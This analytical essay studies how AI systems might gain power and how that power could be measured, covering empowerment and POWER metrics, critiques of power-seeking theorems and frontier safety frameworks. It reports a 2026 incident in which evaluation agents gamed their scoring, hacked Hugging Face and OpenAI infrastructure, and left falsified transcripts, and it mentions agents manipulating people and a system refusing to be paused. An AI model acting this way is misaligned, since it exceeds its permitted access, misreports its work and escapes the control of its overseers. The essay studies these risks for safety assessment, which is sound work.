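Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. His explanation is that much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal capitalist means, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting the world.

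The national comparison is weak evidence about causes, because rich countries can afford the schools and nutrition that raise test scores. The general point is still plausible, and it may apply to AI. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, so an AI system may be more like a nation than a lone inventor. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that human groups need different people for technical and social skills, and that power goes to whoever can direct the others. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of its copies could cooperate.

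Copies help most when a task needs only one success. Suppose that each copy has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a computer network. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 700 copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

But copies of the same model have the same blind spots. If 0.5% is instead the chance that the model can find a way in at all, 700 copies will fail together 99.5% of the time. Real cases are probably somewhere in between.

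The copies would also face organisations rather than isolated individuals. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says that "superintelligence is already all around us" in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. A group of AI agents attacking a bank would face the bank, its suppliers and the police, all of whom can use AI too. The agents' main advantage would be easier communication, but they would be held back most by the fact that, for now, the organisations they oppose own the computers the agents run on.

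### Money, labour and authority

To turn intelligence into money, a system needs something to sell, customers who trust it and an account to hold the payments. Good work alone isn't enough, which may be why the 15 real businesses that AI agents started for Andon Labs all lost money. Competition also limits what a system can earn. If a thousand firms sell translations by the same model, the price will fall towards the cost of running it. A system earns much more if it can do something its rivals can't, such as predict share prices, but then other traders and regulators have a reason to stop dealing with it.

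An AI agent with money can easily hire people for ordinary work. The agent that paid someone to deliver beer needed only a website, a payment and a willing courier. Loyalty, secrecy and help with something obviously harmful are much harder to buy. An agent with $1 million could commission an advertising campaign, but it would find it hard to hire a chemist for work that any chemist would recognise as making a weapon. Payments also leave records, and a bank that becomes suspicious can freeze the account.

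Turning persuasion into authority is harder, because authority requires many people to accept the same arrangement at once and to keep accepting it. Winning an argument changes one person's mind, often briefly. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. Legal obstacles are also common, such as Albania's rule that ministers must be citizens.

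A system could avoid most of this by persuading one person who already has authority. It doesn't need to run a company's finance department if the head of finance will approve its payments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions an incident involving Anthropic in which agents manipulated people into helping them. A company can make this harder by requiring two people to approve anything important, preferably people who don't both rely on the same AI for advice.

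Authority converts into the other kinds of power more easily than they convert into authority. A government can raise taxes, hire workers, buy computers and give orders to the police. An AI system that actually chose the winners of public contracts would direct large sums without owning any money, and companies would study its preferences without being persuaded to. This power depends on people continuing to obey. A court can overturn the system's decisions, a legislature can cut its budget, and officials can ignore it, although these checks weaken if nobody remembers how to do the work without it.

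This route also requires the least ability, since people can give authority to a mediocre system. *AI is not normal technology* notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". Using a model is different from letting it decide, but institutions with great authority are evidently eager to adopt AI. If they delegate one decision after another, this could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

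### Computing power and copies

To make more copies of itself, an AI system needs chips, electricity and a copy of its *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. With all three, starting another copy takes minutes. But computing time costs money, data centre owners can refuse to sell it, and developers can guard the weights.

Copies of an AI system could pay for more copies if their work earned more than it cost. If each round of spending turns a dollar into r dollars, then n rounds turn it into rⁿ dollars. The agents in Andon Labs' 15 businesses took in about 23 cents for every dollar they spent, even without counting the cost of running the models. At that rate, a dollar shrinks to about one cent after three rounds. At $1.10 per dollar, it grows to about $117 after 50 rounds. Near the break-even point, a fairly small improvement in business skill could turn a system that always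 needs a sponsor into one that can pay for its own growth. Growth would slow as the copies began to compete for the same customers, but perhaps only after there were a great many of them.

### Hacking as a shortcut

All these conversions depend on somebody's agreement. A customer has to buy, a worker has to accept the job, and a data centre operator has to rent out machines. Hacking avoids the need for agreement. An agent can use a stolen password to gain an administrator's authority without persuading the administrator, or hijack a server to get computing power without paying for it.

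Hacking therefore connects cognitive capability to the other dimensions more directly than most skills do, and it is also among AI's strongest skills. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework.

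Stolen power usually lasts only until somebody notices. The owner of a hijacked server can disconnect it, and a bank can reverse some fraudulent transfers. A hacker may also be able to give orders that nobody obeys. Someone who broke into a general's email account could send an order to attack, but the officers who received it might telephone to check. Hacking works best where machines carry out commands automatically. Davis argued in 2014 that conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well should control things like the power grid and nuclear weapons, and that these programs need protection from sabotage by AI. Hackers can attack conventional programs too, so protecting them probably matters more than keeping them simple.

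### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for the report and focused on July 7 to 13.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

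Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. They believed that the automatic scoring would check how they had obtained the data, so they set out to deceive it or tamper with it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

| Dimension | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| Cognitive capability | High skill at hacking, but a mistaken idea of what they needed |
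| Physical action | None that METR describes |
| Economic leverage | Almost none: no reported money, but some use of computing that somebody else had rented |
| Political and social influence | Almost none over people, but a lot over other agents |
| Autonomy | High: they worked for days without human direction, but on OpenAI's computers |

An assessor who averaged these dimensions would have found the group unremarkable. It did serious damage because the agents could break in using hacking skill and autonomy, without needing money or human allies.

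Their numbers helped partly because when one agent discovered something, the rest could use it. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a first way in. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds switched to the attack, and that afternoon a third agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Agents that joined the board later could start from what others had already learned, much as people do with culture.

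The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. No person had put it in charge, but it had power over the others in Dahl's sense if they would otherwise have done something else. The agents developed signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

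Some agents took risks for the group that would have made no sense for an agent working alone, volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but might produce information for the rest. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressured those with little of their budget left. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. It is less sure how much the coordination helped the agents towards their goal and how much it distracted them.

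The group's size did not correct its basic mistake. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up, so METR believes they could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had. The group also never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. An assessor who tested only that agent would have learned very little about the group.

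According to OpenAI, agents tried to create Hugging Face accounts, but there is no sign that any succeeded. They could run code on Hugging Face's servers but apparently could not sign up as ordinary users. If so, getting the company's acceptance was harder for them than bypassing it.

The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR does not know why they ended. The agents had also found little in Hugging Face that helped them, and the company cut off their access on July 13. However many agents there were, they all depended on computers that someone else controlled, but that dependence was weakening. Towards the end of the period, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI has said that they compromised more of it after July 13, which was outside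 METR's investigation.

The scale of the incident also made it hard for people to find out what had happened. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

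Yudkowsky and colleagues quote Patel's description of the summer's agent groups as AI "civilizations" that repeatedly started, got wiped out and started again. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen was writing in September 2026, so that would mean between March and September 2027. The July attack makes the first part of such a takeover, breaking into many systems at once, much easier to believe. It is weaker evidence that agents could hold on to those systems against owners trying to get them back, since these agents weren't trying to last and many of their runs ended within days.

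### Limits that intelligence does not remove

*The Power of Intelligence* considers a superintelligence with arbitrarily large cognitive ability and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system would also apply to every less intelligent one, so the thought experiment is a good way to separate real limits from temporary weaknesses.

One limit is the time experiments take. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't regard this as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing or whether regulators could work differently. But suppose one candidate drug in ten works and a trial takes six years. A system that always picked the right candidate would save a company nine failed trials, but the successful one would still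 take six years. To shorten it, the system would need an early sign that reliably predicts the later result, and showing that the sign is reliable also takes experiments.

The same limit applies to gaining power. An agent can't work out by reasoning alone how a particular government will respond to a threat, or whether an untested machine will work. Sometimes it has to try, and a failed attempt may reveal what it is doing.

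Some systems are also unpredictable, because small errors in measuring them grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions adds only about ten days to the useful forecast, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. An AI system that plans to gain power over several years would face many such uncertainties, including elections, wars and the actions of other AI systems. It could prepare for several possible outcomes, but that would take more resources than preparing for one.

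It is hard to know in advance which problems are like this. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI not to beat people at forecasting or persuasion, because people already perform close to the best possible level. *AI is not normal technology* replies that people also seemed stuck at around 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. It cites research showing that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and a projection that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. They would have to clearly outperform those forecasters, not just match them, to refute the prediction. AI has already beaten elite debaters at persuasion in conversations about policy, though getting people to act against their own interests may be much harder.

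Human consent is a different sort of limit, which applies to the kinds of power that consist of other people's cooperation. Money is worth something only if people accept it, and an official has authority only if others obey. Greater intelligence could help a system win consent, but could not make it unnecessary.

Consent protects people least against power that doesn't rely on their cooperation, such as control of weapons or of factories that run without workers. Consent is also harder to withdraw once people depend on a system, and they can't withdraw it from something they haven't noticed. Hugging Face never agreed to let the agents in, and it cut them off two days after they first ran code on its servers.

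## Measuring power as a whole

If a system can turn one kind of power into another, a list of its separate strengths may understate what it can do, so it would be useful to measure its power as a whole. Some formal measures don't distinguish between kinds of power and depend only on how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. An assessor could also score a system on each of the five dimensions and combine the scores, which is easier but harder to justify.

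### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information that a sender can get through a line. In symbols,

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where s is the agent's present situation, A is its action and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I(A; S′) is how much S′ reveals about A, in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

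*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that if each action's outcome is certain and n different outcomes are possible, empowerment is log₂ n bits. It can't be higher because a variable with n possible values can't carry more than log₂ n bits. The agent can reach this limit by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions with equal probability. A robot that can go to any of four rooms therefore has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot locked in one room has 0.

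Taking the maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, only one of which has a different effect from the rest. If the agent chose at random, it would nearly always get the common outcome, so its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time. Unreliable effects reduce empowerment. If a switch has two positions but the lamp does the wrong thing 11% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about half a bit.

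*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that when there is noise, empowerment soon becomes impossible to calculate exactly, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps. Empowerment also covers only what the agent can perceive, so a factory robot's ability to poison a river would not count unless the robot had a sensor in the river. More seriously, all outcomes count equally, so a robot that can turn a lamp four different colours has as much empowerment as a system that can put a national power grid into four different states.

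### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and their measure, which they write as POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

A goal is a function R that gives every state a reward. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent collects if it starts in state s and always acts optimally, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is between 0 and 1). E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

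In a simple case, an agent in state s has to move to one of k end states, where it stays forever. The rewards of the end states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

1. An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, M. It collects R(s) now and M at every later step, so V\*(s) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ).
2. Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves just M, so POWER is the average value of M.
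3. M is below some number x only if all k rewards are below x, which has probability xᵏ. M is therefore above x with probability 1 − xᵏ.
4. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of the probability that it exceeds x, so POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

| End states | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
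| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

An agent with no choices has a POWER score of 0.5, because an average goal is half satisfied by luck. A POWER score therefore means little to readers who don't know that baseline. Each doubling of an agent's options adds one bit of empowerment but less and less POWER. That seems right for measuring how well an agent can achieve its goals, since a diner who can already choose from a thousand restaurants gains little from a thousand more, but it makes POWER a poor way to track a system whose options are still growing.

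POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If nearly all of them reward being switched off, a switched-off agent has the most POWER. And POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give silly results. An optimal player would pick the winning lottery numbers, but we wouldn't say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by replacing optimal action with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which can each be reached through only one of an astronomical number of actions. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows about all five has 5/6. This version is more useful to an assessor because it separates what the environment allows (5/6) from what a particular system can use (3/4).

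### Do the POWER theorems show that AI will seek power?

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. If an agent can end up switched off or in any of nine other end states, and the rewards are independent, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so being switched off is best for only one goal in ten. They also conjecture that agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

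The theorems concern optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve, and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Even in theory, an action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often. In one small environment, going north leads to more POWER than going northeast (0.75 against 0.67) but is optimal half as often, because a high average doesn't mean that most goals favour the action.

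The philosopher David Thorstad objects to using these theorems in arguments about catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue power from the much stronger claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

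One of his objections is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent that would resist being switched off doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone. POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save the whales.

Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which developers replace the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If there were 91 of them alongside the nine ordinary end states, the same counting would make Dreamland optimal for 91% of goals. If this counting predicts well what agents will do, developers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But if an agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same and equally pointless, then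 counting states isn't a reliable way to predict whether it would avoid being switched off either.

I think this is his best argument. It is also a problem for POWER and empowerment as measurements, because both scores depend on how finely somebody divides up the world.

Thorstad also questions what we can learn about any actual agent from claims about "most goals". The theorems compare a goal with versions of it that swap the rewards of different states. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those rewards would put robbery first, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with such values. Training likewise shapes an AI system's values, so its goals are not chosen at random.

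*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies to an earlier version of this critique and concedes that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, in which case the usefulness of power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It argues that the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that would let it get almost anything it might want. This doesn't fully answer the bank robbery example, since someone who wants to be rich *and honest* can't achieve that by robbing a bank, no matter how much money the bank holds.

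The disagreement therefore depends on whether trained systems reliably care about such things. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused for good moral reasons. That is weak evidence about behaviour, since METR found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also recognised the attack as unethical and joined in anyway. Those agents were trying to pass a test, though, not to rule anyone. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't settle the matter, and settling it will mostly require evidence about how particular systems behave.

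### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Calculating empowerment or POWER exactly requires knowing what every action leads to, which is possible for a puzzle but not for the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates empowerment from text records of what agents saw and did. It measures *effective* empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about the future given how the agent actually behaves, rather than the maximum over all the ways it could behave.

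The method picks a moment in an agent's run and a later observation some random number of steps ahead. A language model turns the text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same position get similar lists. A neural network then learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys, once using only what the agent saw and once also using what it did. If including the action helps a lot, the action had a large effect on the future.

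Song and colleagues checked the method on two games for which they could calculate the true values, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the game positions in the same order. When the researchers paraphrased the game's descriptions, the new method was off by about 0.05 bits on the grid, compared with about 0.30 bits for simple counting.

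Effective empowerment also tends to rise with performance. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step on the grid, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and rewards fell too. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, its rank correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of four areas, but only 0.39 when the researchers pooled all the areas. The measure therefore seems better for comparing agents on similar tasks than across different ones. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3, are well behind today's.

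The most promising result for safety came from a version of the test in which the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. The method was not programmed to treat logging in as important, and the agent got no reward for it. Typing valid details still scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True values can't be negative on average, so the negative score also shows how rough the estimates are. A monitor based on this method might detect an agent gaining access that its developers had not thought to watch for.

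Some of the method's failures are also informative. Qwen2.5-32B scored highly on Reddit tasks that it mostly failed, because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment and browsed the real internet. Song and colleagues rightly count this as a case where empowerment does not predict success, but a safety assessor would want to know about it. An uninformative failure occurred on customer-service tasks that all the models nearly always failed. The smaller models tried to use tools that didn't exist, got back many different error messages, and scored higher than the larger one.

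The main limitation for judging power is the word "effective", because power includes what a system could do but doesn't. An agent that refuses to log in, or hides that it can, would look weaker than it is. Options also differ in quality. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

### Power over people

Measures of a single agent's options also miss much of its power over others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. An alternative is to measure how much power the people around the system have left.

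Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare ways of doing this in a model where a robot assists one person without knowing the person's goal. One option is the person's empowerment. Another is "individual power", which depends on the probability C(g) that the person would achieve each possible goal g if they pursued it:

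I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. With ζ = 2, someone who could certainly achieve any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of individual power. If each goal would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and individual power is 0 bits, the same as for someone who can achieve only one goal, but with certainty.

A person can have plenty of empowerment without being able to get anything they want. If a kitchen robot lets its owner choose from a million display colours but always cooks soup, the owner has about 20 bits of empowerment but can't get pasta. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider "goal revelation", how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This can be high even when the person always fails. If the robot cooks curry for everyone who wants pasta, soup for everyone who wants curry and pasta for everyone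 who wants soup, nobody gets the meal they want, but an observer can work out from each meal exactly what the person wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high individual power guarantees some goal revelation, and that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. But in their simulations, the three measures agreed on which state was best for the person only about half the time. An assessor who wants to know whether people can still achieve their goals should therefore measure that directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using records of a deployed system to compare how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often those outcomes would happen by chance.

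This could also give a version of Dahl's measure for AI. If customers who want to cancel a subscription succeed 90% of the time when an AI agent follows one policy and 50% when it follows another, the agent's power over that outcome is the difference, 40 percentage points. But somebody has to decide which goals to include, and the measure could miss the power of a system that changes what people want, because those people might still be able to achieve all their goals.

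Adding up power across a population also requires deciding whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. With a simple average, an AI system could take everything from one person and give it to someone else without changing the average. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rules this out by requiring that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person. It also requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged.

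These rules are meant for an AI system that tries to increase human power. Using the measure this way may be riskier than using it only for monitoring. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) expects such a system to have many desirable incentives, but warns that it might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused if doing so increased the total.

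### Combining the five dimensions

An assessor who combines scores for the five dimensions also has to decide whether a high score on one dimension can make up for low scores on others. For example, a specialist system might score 0.9 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other four, while an all-rounder scores 0.4 on all five.

| Rule | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.26 | 0.40 |
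| Geometric mean | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic mean treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so losing 0.1 of cognitive capability and gaining 0.1 of economic leverage leaves the result unchanged. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. Halving one score and doubling another leaves it unchanged, but a single zero makes it zero, which implies that a system lacking one kind of power has no power at all. Using the maximum assumes that only the strongest dimension matters.

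These rules are all cases of the power mean, which raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the maximum is the limit as p grows. The all-rounder scores higher than the specialist at p = 1.9 (0.400 against 0.398) but lower at p = 2 (0.400 against 0.412). It is hard to imagine any evidence about AI that would justify using 2 rather than 1.9.

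The scores themselves are just as arbitrary. Suppose an agent controls $10,000 and the scale for economic leverage runs from $1 to $100 million. The agent scores about 0.0001 on a linear scale and 0.5 on a logarithmic one. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that putting several properties on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them interchangeable or determine how to weight them.

They also argue against multiplying risk factors in one universal formula, because a zero on any factor would make the result zero. METR described no physical abilities in the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so multiplying the five dimensions would have given those agents a power score of zero. Multiplying by autonomy makes sense when the worry is a system acting alone, because a system with no autonomy can't do much by itself. It is wrong for misuse, because such a system can still give a person dangerous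 help.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a separate function for each route to harm. The function for a misaligned system includes its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and degree of misalignment, as well as how weak the safeguards are. The function for misuse leaves out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and replaces misalignment with the severity of the misuse. They don't specify the functions' form or weights, so for now an assessor can use the proposal to decide what to examine, but not to calculate a score.

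A single number may still be useful for deciding which systems to examine first. The highest of the five dimension scores is probably the safest choice, because it would flag a system that is powerful on only one dimension, though it would also raise some false alarms. It would miss a system whose moderate abilities are dangerous in combination, so an assessor should also examine the full power profile, which describes the system, as deployed, on each of the five dimensions.

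The AI Power Disparity Index, a proposed measure of how AI shifts power within society, runs into the same problem. It would measure the power of groups of people and organisations (academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments), not of AI systems. Its designers want an index partly because simple figures such as the Human Development Index have influenced policy. But they follow Dahl in treating power as a relation between two actors, and they doubt that one number could describe a technology company's power over everyone else. The index has no results yet because experts still have to choose its indicators through several rounds of surveys and interviews.

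Its categories would also work for an AI system. They include the *bases* of one actor's power over another (its resources), the *means* by which it uses them, the *scope* of behaviour it can affect, and the *degree* to which it changes the probability of each action. The designers add the burden on one side of exerting influence and on the other of complying or refusing. For a system that ranks bids for an official, the base is the right to rank them, the means is the ranking, and the scope is the choice of contractor. In the earlier example, the degree was 0.65. The burden of refusing is the time the official spends justifying a departure from the ranking, and a government that wanted to reduce the system's power could start by requiring officials to justify following the ranking too.

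## What safety assessments test today

Each of the leading AI companies has a safety framework, a set of public rules that name particular dangerous abilities and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given threshold. The companies don't score a system's power as a whole. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks.

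### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. It has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** AI could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that might do catastrophic damage.
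- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use AI for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, so that sabotage by them could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
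- **Automated research and development.** AI could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

Anthropic's "capability or usage" threshold for misaligned systems depends heavily on usage. A company could push a model over this threshold without improving the model, by relying on it more and giving it more access. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. Inside AI companies, a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

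Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That condition will be hard to meet because several companies are so close in capability.

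OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical one. One sign of Critical capability in self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for the same kind of risk is a doubling of the pace, so the two companies could judge the same acceleration differently.

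The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only area in which OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards separately as "research categories". It considers these potentially severe but is still developing threat models and tests for them.

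Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and misalignment together with AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reports that the company added manipulation in September 2025, out of concern that models could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 the company added lower-profile "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

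### The EU Code of Practice

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, providers start from risks and then look for what could cause them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

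*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of these risks. The law firm BCLP gives offensive hacking and evading human oversight as examples of capabilities. Its examples of propensities include unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and "lawlessness". The affordances include a model's tools, its access to physical systems, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

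Suppose a water company connects a model to its pumps. Before release, the model's developer can test whether it can operate pumps and whether it tends to invent sensor readings, but may not know about the connection. Putting affordances on the list obliges the developer to think about likely connections, but doesn't provide a way to measure them.

The Code also requires providers to report serious incidents. BCLP says they have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code therefore covers some physical and economic harm after it happens, even where nobody tests for it beforehand.

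### A system card, dimension by dimension

Companies publish their test results in *system cards*, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Both names refer to the same model, with the same cognitive capability, deployed in two ways. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos.

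Most of the safety testing concerned cognitive capability:

| What Anthropic assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background |
| Help with new chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| Automated AI research | Low risk; well below the company's human researchers and engineers |
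| Hacking | The strongest of any model Anthropic had released |

Anthropic responded to the weapons results with safeguards, since it couldn't easily remove the knowledge. It kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model and widened the safety margin of the programs that block hacking requests, even though this meant refusing some harmless requests. All users could still look for vulnerabilities in source code. The card reports no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1.

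METR checked the conclusion about AI research, but mostly by reviewing information from Anthropic. METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR's review is a useful second opinion, but much weaker than a full independent test.

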